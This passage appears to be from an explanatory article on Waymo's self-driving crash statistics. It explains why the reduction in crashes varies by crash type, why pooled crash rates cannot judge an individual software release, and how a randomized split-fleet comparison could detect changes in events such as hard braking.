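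Other drivers' reactions to Waymo's cars may explain part of why the reduction in crashes varies by type. The cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than human rates predict, but in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer. A car that brakes where a human would not could cause front-to-rear crashes. However, the figures include crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver cannot stop an inattentive one from hitting the car from behind.

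The crash rates would not have revealed any of the failures in the school-bus and freeway recalls, because none of these led to a collision. The rates are also of little use for judging a single release. Waymo pools its releases because dividing the miles among them would leave too few crashes to compare. A release that caused 25 percent more injury crashes than the usual 0.67 per million miles would have to drive about 90 million miles, a third of the fleet's total, for an even chance of showing a statistically significant rise. Waymo replaced the school-bus release after about two months in service.

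Crash totals therefore can't show how the next version will do, and Waymo judges new releases through a separate process. A company could learn more by installing a new release on a randomly chosen half of its cars and comparing the halves on the same streets in the same weeks. For an event that occurs 50 times per million miles, such as some kinds of hard braking, the company would need about 3 million miles in each half to have an even chance of detecting a 25 percent rise. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole release, but not which change caused it. It would also miss any gradual adaptation by local drivers, who would treat both halves of the fleet the same way.
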